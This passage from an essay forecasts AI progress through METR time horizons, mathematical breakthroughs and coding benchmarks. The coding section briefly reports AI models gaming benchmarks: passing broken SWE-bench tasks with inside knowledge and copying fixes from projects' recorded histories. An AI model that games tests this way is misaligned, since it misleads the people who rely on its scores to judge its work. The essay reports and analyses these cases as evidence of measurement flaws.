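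| 40 times | 11 | 21 | 32 |
| 50 times | 11 | 23 | 34 |
| 100 times | 13 | 27 | 40 |

The lag depends much more on the growth rate than on the size of the gap. Widening the gap from 50 times to 100 adds only one doubling time to the lag, while lengthening the doubling time from four months to six makes the whole lag 50% longer.

The lag stays constant only if both domains grow at the same rate. Suppose the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months in software and every six months in computer use. Software then gains three doublings a year and computer use two, so the ratio between the two lengths doubles every year. A forecaster who measured the lag once and assumed it was fixed would predict the automation of office work too early.

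### Whether computer use has kept pace

METR's comparison for computer use dates from March 2025. With a 23-month lag, computer use would reach the software horizons of that time, around 100 minutes, in about February 2027. OSWorld can't test this directly because most of its tasks take a person a few minutes at most, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could handle 100 minutes of work. OSWorld can still show whether growth has continued at about the expected rate.

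In the summer of 2025, the benchmark's makers released OSWorld-Verified, a version with repaired tasks and checks. Scores from before and after the revision aren't comparable. On the new version, Anthropic reported 42.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, and 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, slightly above the 72% that people scored on the original version.

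The time-horizon formula roughly converts these scores into doublings of the time horizon. Going from 42.2% to 75% multiplies the odds of success by about 4.1. With a slope of 0.6, that takes about 2.4 doublings if all the tasks are the same length, and more if they vary. Over nine and a half months, this is one doubling every four months or slightly faster, so the time horizon for computer use seems to have grown about as fast as METR's lag calculation assumed. This only checks the order of magnitude, because the slope comes from software tasks and the companies ran the test with their own settings.

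Part of the original gap may have had little to do with planning or reasoning. In the OSWorld paper, 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. A domain held back by one narrow weakness can catch up quickly when developers fix it, but that would be weak evidence about other late domains. METR is not sure that poor clicking explains the low horizon on WebArena, where models could also read a page's underlying structure.

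### Self-driving as a late domain

The comparison with self-driving is much less reassuring. Tesla's software improved by about 0.6 doublings a year, while a domain that doubles every four months gains three. The gap therefore grows by 2.4 doublings, or a factor of about five, each year, so any single figure for the lag would soon be out of date. At Tesla's measured rate, 5.6 doublings would take more than nine years.

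Driving also requires much higher reliability than coding. A coding agent that fails half the time can still be useful, because someone can run it again and keep the attempt that passes the tests. Collisions can't be undone, so commercial self-driving needs very long stretches without serious failure, a standard far above the 50% reliability at which METR compares most other domains.

METR had data on only one domain with short horizons, computer use, which was too little evidence to show whether such domains would catch up or stagnate. This uncertainty matters for forecasts of economic transformation, because full automation depends on the last skills that AI acquires. Rapid growth in coding horizons may therefore give early warning of automated software work but little indication of when AI will acquire those last skills.

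### Where length does not measure difficulty

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Video is a clear exception. On one benchmark of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on clips under two minutes and 67.4% on those of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that trend would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. Much of a long video may be irrelevant to the question, so METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions where annotators had marked the relevant segments. The length of those segments made almost no difference to its accuracy. METR suspects that a question about a long video doesn't require many more steps than one about a short video.

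On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, o1's success also had no significant relation to the job's price. METR therefore excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if most models have a slope below 0.25, which means that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. It also counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split up, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks rather than one long task.

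Even in software, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, and the relation was close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Time horizons grew through the two-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of that growth was easier than the doubling time suggests. If computer-use tasks follow a similar pattern, much of their 50-fold gap could close quickly too.

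Errors in the human times affect horizons more than growth rates. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people successfully completing only 5 of them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how several such uncertainties affect the results, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

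### From clean tasks to real work

METR mostly times people who are new to the code they are working on. On some of METR's own software jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and AI performance matched the contractors' times better than the staff's. At that ratio, a 40-hour horizon corresponds to about two to eight hours of a maintainer's time.

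This could explain much of the apparent conflict between METR's horizons and reports from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how coding agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. If those durations are how long the tasks take the researchers themselves, the 50% horizon is a little over two hours, at the bottom of the range that the contractor comparison suggests.

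The difference is larger at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google with the horizons METR's trend implies for the same models. Faisal gives Naam's figures for real work as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The implied horizons are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam concludes that popular forecasts badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

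The direction of that finding is convincing, but the multiples are less reliable. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from the models' ECI scores, and that conversion is uncertain. Some tasks that employees assign may also be impossible, an objection Naam addresses in an addendum. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours on possible tasks, but 15% of the tasks it receives are impossible. With the usual slope, its 50% horizon would fall only to about 80 minutes, but its 80% horizon would fall from 24 minutes to five.

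Real work is also messier than a benchmark. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features of messiness, such as whether the environment changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their success rates improved at similar speeds on the messier and less messy halves. If that continues, messiness delays automation without stopping it. However, even the messier half was scored automatically, so the result may not extend to work that only people can judge.

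METR's November update includes a few tasks of that harder kind. Models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The designs have improved somewhat. According to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". With so few tasks and no automatic pass mark, METR can't yet estimate a doubling time for that kind of judgement.

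## Mathematics as an indicator

Mathematics has the clearest record of any candidate domain, because each theorem has a date and computers can check many of the proofs. In about three years, AI went from unreliable addition to gold-medal-level scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Nobody yet knows how far these results precede transformative AI, but they show how much warning each stage gave of the next.

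### From school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve a high-school competition problem in 2024. Specialised systems were well ahead. Grant Sanderson says in the June 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that one of them would have won gold at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad if the contest had set more geometry and less combinatorics.

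General-purpose models reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Members of OpenAI's team told Scientific American that they wanted methods that would also work outside mathematics. By January 2026, AI had helped change the status of several problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős from open to solved. Some of that work was autonomous, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI’s latest model shows breakthroughs in solving longstanding math problems*, while in other cases a model had found relevant earlier research. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported that there had still been no single world-beating breakthrough, though some results matched work in professional journals.

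Much bigger results began in May.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Kind of work | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture | Counterexample | Checked the argument and later improved it |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem | Construction of a flow that breaks down | Ran 10,000 agents; the origin of the method is in dispute |
| 6 October | 722 manuscripts from OpenAI | Mixed | Mostly wrote a single prompt per problem |
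| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Proof | Supplied early ideas and direction |
| 2 December | Invariant subspace problem | Counterexample | Confirmed the argument |

The unit distance conjecture concerned how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements with more pairs than Erdős had thought possible. A writer for the Mathematical Association of America attributes the success to known approaches, the assumption that Erdős was wrong, and persistence. Fields medalist Timothy Gowers would have accepted the proof for the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's top journal, "without any hesitation", The Decoder reports. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, considered it the first autonomous AI result that was exciting in itself and not just as a leading indicator, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s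 math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*.

That summer, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* settled ten more questions that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. People wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model then formalised them, as Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

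The Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems, is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI proved that they can, using 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens (pieces of text) over 88 hours. In *Noam Brown*, Patel (2026) compares this to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work, as Live Science (2026) reports in *Why would you ruin your career?*. Because of this dispute, outsiders can't tell how much of the method the agents found on their own.

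Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a letter that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had been combining two different ideas in a simplified setting, and guided Anthropic's model Claude towards the corresponding version of the full problem. Claude then supplied dozens of surprising steps and, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and a group of independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

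The invariant subspace problem is a decades-old question about whether certain transformations of an infinite-dimensional space always keep some smaller subspace within itself. An internal Anthropic model found a counterexample, which fits into a five-page paper signed by Claude, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

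### How much notice each stage gave

Ten months passed between olympiad gold and the unit distance result, and six more before the Riemann proof, which was enough notice for an attentive expert to act on. In March 2025, Litt offered 3:1 odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025 on its own and at a human expert's cost. In February 2026, three months before the unit distance result, Litt expected to lose the bet (Marginal Revolution, *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026).

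But forecasts for the largest problems, including Litt's, were far too cautious. In a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI, Litt put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within ten years at about 15%, and expected AI to solve no Millennium problem on its own in that time. Spread evenly, 15% over ten years is about 1.6% a year, and the proof came within the first year. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that any additional Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Williams, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The Metaculus forecast was about 2035 just before the announcement, although Mowshowitz notes that many of the site's users don't update their forecasts.

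Even a close look at the problem itself gave an ambiguous signal. On 12 August, three months before the proof, Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem.

Part of the error probably came from judging difficulty by human working time. In a July 2025 comment reproduced by Willison (2025), Litt pointed out that Olympiad contestants spend about 1.5 hours on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt told Epoch AI that the biggest obstacle in mathematics, as in other jobs, was that models could not do anything that takes a person six months. Once they could do software projects of that length, he said, high-quality mathematics would be no surprise. The high-quality mathematics came first, while the leading models' time horizon on METR's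 tasks was about a working week. A famous proof is therefore poor evidence that AI can sustain six months of ordinary work.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, the probability on one real-money market that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction but thinks the old price was too low.

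### What is left to measure

The hardest tier of FrontierMath went from demanding to saturated in less than a year. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record from 19% to 31%, according to Epoch AI figures reported in Blockchain News' *GPT-5.2 Pro Achieves Breakthrough Performance in Mathematics on FrontierMath Tier 4*. That autumn, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, compared with 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

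Even before FrontierMath saturated, it measured something different in models than in people. Litt argues that such tests mostly measure knowledge when a model takes them. A person who needs an intermediate result has to do a lot of reasoning to work out that it might exist and then prove it or look it up, whereas a model that has memorised the literature can recall it. Litt said that a person who could match the models of January 2026 on FrontierMath would probably be a very successful researcher, but that the models were not.

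Epoch AI's own analysis supports this. It had rated each problem for the background knowledge it required, its execution (how long and fiddly the solution was), and the creativity involved. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems with higher ratings for background or execution, but its results did not correlate with the creativity ratings. Problem setters also usually know how to solve their problems already, so existing techniques are normally enough.

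Open problems avoid this because nobody knows the answers. For FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI set out to collect unsolved questions whose answers a program can check. But an ordinary program can usually check only whether someone has constructed a particular object. According to Litt, some areas of algebraic geometry have no such questions. Where mathematicians want an infinite family of objects, the program may be able to check only the first few. Epoch's later list of 68 Erdős problems loosens this restriction by accepting proofs in Lean.

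An unsolved problem isn't necessarily hard, either. Litt says that for some constructions, the best previous attempt is a simple search that somebody ran on a laptop over a weekend. Litt would ask mathematicians to rate each problem's difficulty in advance, so that nobody can decide afterwards that whatever AI solved must have been easy.

First Proof, a challenge organised by mathematicians, depends on human experts rather than automatic checking. Entrants have to produce a complete argument for each of ten research-level problems that its authors had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten, and The Washington Post (2026) reported that mathematicians held a second round in June. Expert checking covers more kinds of mathematics than automatic checking does, but it needs scarce specialists and produces few data points.

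When OpenAI published its ten results in the summer, it did not say how many other problems it had tried, as Willison (2026) pointed out. The October release is better in this respect. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems (Mowshowitz, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*) and reported solutions or progress on 372, or about 9% (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). If OpenAI or anyone else gave the next model the problems left unsolved, the new rate would be a far better measure of progress than a proof of another famous theorem.

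### Proving, asking and building

Mathematicians do several kinds of work, and AI has advanced much further in some than in others. The philosopher Toby Ord set out the main kinds in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026). This table follows his list but separates counterexamples from other proofs and updates the record to December.

| Kind of work | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Numerical calculation | Automatic since the 20th century |
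| Symbolic manipulation, such as solving equations | Largely automatic after 40 years of software |
| Refuting a claim with a counterexample | AI has settled famous cases |
| Proving a stated claim | AI has settled famous cases, sometimes with human direction |
| Asking good questions | Little evidence either way |
| Opening new fields | No clear case |

Most of the results that made headlines in 2026 came from finding an object with the right properties, such as an arrangement of points or a flow that breaks down. The Riemann hypothesis is the main exception, since a proof has to cover infinitely many cases.

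Ord argues that even a perfect ability to prove theorems would leave out the most important work, which is finding good questions. There are more possible statements one journal line long than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that took these statements in order, and could prove any true one in a microsecond, would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out. Mathematicians find good questions while generating only a tiny fraction of the bad ones.

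Ord also gives a rough way to measure how much of a result is already in the question:

information in a yes-or-no question = information in the resulting theorem − 1 bit

A theorem that takes 300 bits to write down can be split into a 299-bit question and a one-bit answer. These bit counts measure length, not the effort needed to find the answer. The unit distance problem, for example, stayed open for 80 years even though only one bit was missing.

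New fields matter still more to Ord, because they make new questions possible. Somebody could have explained the basic ideas of curved space and fractals to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand, yet they took another two thousand years to appear. Ord doesn't claim that AI is incapable of such work. But there is no good benchmark for asking questions, and so no good reward to train on. A model would have to pick up the skill from reading mathematics or learning to prove things.

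Five months before the Riemann proof, Sanderson proposed a useful test based on three forms the proof might take. It might connect two fields in which AI was already proficient, which would be little evidence about its ability to do office work. It might be an enormously long argument that nobody learns much from. Or it might require a new body of theory, as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did. In that case, Sanderson would be surprised if the same intelligence didn't spread to the rest of the economy.

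Alpöge says the proof began by combining two different ideas and derives from a known argument by the mathematician Stepanov. It also draws on a very large amount of mathematics. The proof therefore seems to owe more to connecting ideas and persistence than to new theory. This judgement is provisional because Williams reports that the proof is still too long and rough for mathematicians to say whether it contains ideas they can use elsewhere.

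Litt had also named signs to look for: an interesting new definition, a good conjecture, a new theory, or a technique with no precursor in the literature. The Riemann proof may qualify as a new technique. Litt suggests waiting five years to see how many other results people prove with an idea, which is a reasonable test but too slow for early warning. Sanderson expects the first evidence to come when mathematicians start saying that a model helped them decide what to work on. A forecaster could ask a fixed group of mathematicians about this every few months.

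### Patel's argument from mathematics to AI research

In November 2026 Patel argued that AI research would soon go the way of mathematics. The argument has four steps:

1. AI advanced so quickly in mathematics because a person or a program can check the results.
2. AI research also has measures of success that a computer can calculate.
3. AI research needs solutions to well-defined problems more than it needs new theory, and such solutions are what AI is good at.
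4. AI will therefore match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. By 2030 it will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

Patel expects a system that is narrowly good at AI research to produce more general successors, so the argument doesn't depend on skill in mathematics carrying over to other jobs. GPT-6, for example, can solve Millennium problems but can't edit Patel's videos.

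Checkability alone does not explain the progress in mathematics, as Patel had said in the June interview. Ordering something from a website is easy to check too, but AI was slow to learn it because sites block anyone who tries the same purchase a thousand times. A domain must also be what Patel calls "grindable", which amounts to Karpathy's conditions that an AI can start over and make many attempts. Some AI research is grindable. Karpathy built a small example in which agents edit a file that trains a language model, and an edit stays if it makes training faster. Training a frontier model is much less grindable because each attempt is very expensive.

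Cindy Wu, replying to Patel on X, objected to the claim about measurement. Wu argued that before anyone can improve a metric, somebody has to define it in a way that AI can't game. In Wu's view, turning vague goals into formal ones is most of the work of building general AI, and Patel skipped that work by assuming that AI would automate the data.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argued that good metrics already exist. Developers judge pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, by the model's errors on text it has not seen. Other measures would suit any kind of AI, such as how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematics problems it solves, or whether it could derive general relativity from texts written before 1700. Methods that work in one domain also tend to work in others. For example, researchers invented the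 transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also works on images.

Patel cited a study done with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. The data improved mainly because machine-learning researchers filtered it and generated synthetic text, which they can do without expertise in any other field.

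The reply works for pre-training, where the metric already existed, but two of Patel's own examples show why it is weaker elsewhere. One is the number of open problems solved, which a developer can raise by training harder on mathematics, without any general improvement. The other is unfamiliar games. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system learns to act in new environments, but still can't do a video editor's job. Wu's objection therefore still applies to the parts of AI research that involve teaching models work that is hard to check.

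The claim about theory is Patel's answer to Ord. Patel accepts that AI has shown little ability to ask deep questions, but says it solved a Millennium problem without asking one. In mathematics the aim is understanding, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth less than a concept such as group theory, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a training method works. Patel says the progress of the past 15 years needed little new theory, citing the transformer as an example. Researchers were already using its central idea, attention, before the 2017 paper, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

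This is the most persuasive part of the argument, but the example also supports Ord. If the pieces had been available for two years, the missing step was choosing that combination from all the others. Choice matters less when attempts take little compute. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts would almost certainly include a success, and a quick check would find it. If each attempt needs a large training run, somebody has to pick the promising ones, and mathematics gives little evidence that AI can do that.

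So the argument gives reason to expect rapid progress in the parts of AI research that take few resources to test. It doesn't establish a date, because the mathematical record doesn't show how large those parts are. Patel also cites the measured acceleration of research at AI companies, which is more direct evidence than the analogy with mathematics.

### How mathematics does as a bellwether

Progress in mathematics signals the automation of hard-to-check work well in advance. Nearly a year and a half after AI reached gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad, people still do most office work, as one would expect from Hilton's forecast. Mathematics may give much less warning of automated AI research, possibly a few months on Patel's timeline.

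Progress in mathematics is linked to progress in other domains mostly through a shared cause. Proving theorems does little to improve AI directly, and the transfer experiments found that training in other domains helps mathematics more than training in mathematics helps them. But the same training methods and large teams of agents should help wherever results are easy to check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Yudkowsky also says that the Riemann hypothesis was the result people most often named in advance as a warning sign. If so, observers didn't single it out just because AI solved it, though the people who chose it may still have been wrong about what a proof would mean. Williams suggests that AI could solve the hardest problems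 in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The main weakness of mathematics as an indicator is false alarms. Astra scored 14.6 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on FrontierMath's hardest tier, but only 0.3 points higher on Artificial Analysis's broad index. On AutomationBench, a test of professional work, its score more than doubled but reached only 41%. A jump in mathematics can therefore come with large gains in some kinds of work and almost none on a general measure.

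Four Millennium problems and thousands of lesser ones remain open, so mathematics can still be used to measure progress. But companies can choose which problems to attack, and Litt suspects that some do it mainly for publicity. Forecasters should give more weight to success rates on lists chosen by someone other than the companies.

A stall in AI's mathematical progress might be more informative than another success. Mathematics has results that are easy to check, problems at every level of difficulty, and companies willing to spend heavily on it. If AI stopped improving there, it would be hard to expect rapid progress in fields where results are harder to check.

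## Coding as an indicator

Better coding can speed up AI progress directly, which better theorem-proving mostly can't. AI laboratories depend on software to filter training data, spread a training run over thousands of chips and score the finished model. A model that writes such programs faster or better shortens the work of building its successor. Coding also helps automate other computer work. People can turn many routine office tasks into scripts, and an AI agent needs software that connects it to a company's records before it can do much with them.

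FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, gives some evidence on the link between coding and research. Its makers took 48 published computer science papers and deleted the code for each paper's main contribution. They then gave AI agents five hours, without internet access, to write something better. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 beat the researchers' code on 28 of the 48 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 22. An agent might match the original code by remembering the paper from training, but it would need more than memory to beat it. However, the benchmark does not test whether agents can find where an improvement is possible, which is a hard part of research, because the missing code shows them where.

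### What tests can and cannot check

Software engineering includes some of the easiest work to check and some of the hardest. Except for the last row, the table draws on the grading methods that *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes for a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin.

| Part of the work | Question | Available check |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Does the program do what the request asked? | Tests, for the cases somebody thought of |
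| Existing features | Does everything that worked before still work? | The project's older tests |
| New tests | Would the agent's own tests catch the fault? | Run them on the old code, where they should fail |
| Scope | Does the change touch only what it needs to? | Limits on files and lines, sometimes a model's judgement |
| Design | Can other programmers understand and extend the code? | A model's judgement against written criteria |
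| Requirements | Is this what the users need? | The users' experience, perhaps months later |

One FrontierCode task shows how two programs can behave identically and still differ in quality. The agent has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest the old way. The output was correct, so an ordinary test would have passed it. But if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. In the benchmark, this counts as a reason to reject the agent's change.

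Such faults accumulate when an agent keeps building on its own code. In early 2026, Orlanski reported results from SlopCodeBench, which tests this. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to copy and paste code, while GPT-5.3 Codex added too many layers of abstraction. Both wrote oversized functions that did too many things, even in solutions that passed. Those models are now several generations old.

### How the older benchmarks wore out

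The first coding benchmarks resembled mathematics tests. HumanEval tested whether models could write short functions, and programming contests consisted of self-contained puzzles with exact rules and hidden tests. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, one more than the best human team. By then, contest problems had become a poor guide to professional programming, which mostly involves changing large programs that other people wrote.

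SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests models on real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and must write its own fix. It passes if hidden tests show that the bug is gone and the older features still work. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the problems and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard measure.

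By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The benchmark itself caused at least part of the slowdown. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a specific function name, and others checked for features that the description didn't include.

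That percentage is about 82 problems. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be 418 out of 500, or about 84%, so the leading models were already near that limit. Some models did have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to a later version of the software. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce a repair from the task's ID alone. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

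The replacement benchmark lost its usefulness even faster. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the company's recommendation of the benchmark. A model that failed every broken task could score at most about 70%, so models that scored higher must have passed some of them. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, and copying explains others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had found models taking solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

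A forecaster who followed these two benchmarks would have seen a plateau and then a surge, but flawed tests distorted both. Models were improving at the time, but the scores were a poor measure of how fast.

### Passing the tests and being merged

METR asked open-source maintainers, who decide whether to accept proposed changes to a project's code, to review AI-written repairs that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. In March 2026, it reported that the maintainers would have rejected about half of them, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their decisions. The repairs came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

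FrontierCode scores solutions by maintainers' standards. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They divided the criteria into blockers, which a solution must meet to be merged, and less important signs of quality. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced the second version in October, with larger tasks and more demanding criteria. The criteria for thoroughness cover things a good programmer would infer without being told. For example, if a report describes a fault in one part of the code and a similar part has the same fault, the agent should repair both.

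| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a new record of 49.1%. The scoring rule is harsh on tasks with many blockers, so this doesn't mean that half of Fable 5.2's code is good enough to merge. If a model meets each blocker 95% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all of them 60% of the time on a task with ten blockers and only 49% of the time on a task with fourteen. FrontierCode 2.0 has 43% more blockers than the original version, so scores would have fallen even if each blocker had been as easy to meet as before.

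The gap between 80% on SWE-Bench Pro and 49% on FrontierCode 2.0 is a poor measure of how much quality lags behind correctness, because the tasks differ and many of FrontierCode's blockers are themselves tests of behaviour. METR's comparison is better because it applied both standards to the same repairs. It also supports the argument about easy checking more directly than a comparison of mathematics with management could, because the models' knowledge of the programs was the same under both standards and they did much better on the one a computer can apply.

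The gap may narrow as developers find ways to train on quality. FrontierCode already converts part of a maintainer's judgement into criteria that a computer or a language model can apply, and developers could use similar criteria as training rewards. Forecasters would learn most from tracking the share of test-passing changes that maintainers accept, measured the same way for each new model. A rapid rise in that share would be evidence that harder-to-check skills were catching up. FrontierCode can't yet provide such a series because Cognition has changed the test twice in less than five months.

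Cognition also keeps the tasks private. This makes it harder for models to learn the answers, but it stops outsiders from auditing the tasks as OpenAI audited SWE-bench. A smaller test by another company gives similar evidence. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code from real businesses, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, resolving 38.8%. But the test has only ten tasks, so each is worth ten percentage points.

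### When an existing program supplies the check

AI does far better on large projects when a finished program shows exactly what the new one should do. MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, gives an agent such a program to recreate without seeing its source code. The agent can read the manual, run the original any number of times and compare the results. To pass, its version must produce exactly the same output on hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides about a third of these tests so the agent can't pass by storing a list of answers.

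Claude Opus 4.7 recreated gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that the work would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. If the engineer worked 40 hours a week, that would make the model 6 to 49 times as fast. Its version failed one of 2,001 tests, so it narrowly missed the strict standard for a solution.

Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at its launch in the summer of 2026 with 56%, though every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes an estimate by the benchmark's authors that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Models have probably seen some of the original programs in training. But memory is unlikely to explain most of the results, because models succeeded on several programs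 they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they had memorised.

Engineers have since done the same kind of work on software that people use. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. One engineer supervising Claude moved its roughly 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. The newsletter Engineer's Codex reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) that one engineer, with a team's support, did most of the work and spent about $120,000 on AI. The engineer estimated that the rebuild would once have taken a team a year or two.

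An existing program is an unusually helpful guide. An agent can test it on thousands of odd cases and get a consistent answer to each within a second, which no customer could provide. Somebody has also already decided which features are worth having, whereas people discover many of the requirements for new software only after they start using it.

Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, tested eight models on building products from an empty workspace (Mercor, 2026). The models often produced polished screens, but the quality of the underlying logic varied by model family. Mercor suggests that tests on existing code may overstate how reliably models build whole products. Mature code already contains decisions about time zones, duplicate records and error messages, which an agent can reuse. The products in this test were copies of existing kinds of software, so a wholly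 original product would probably be harder to build.

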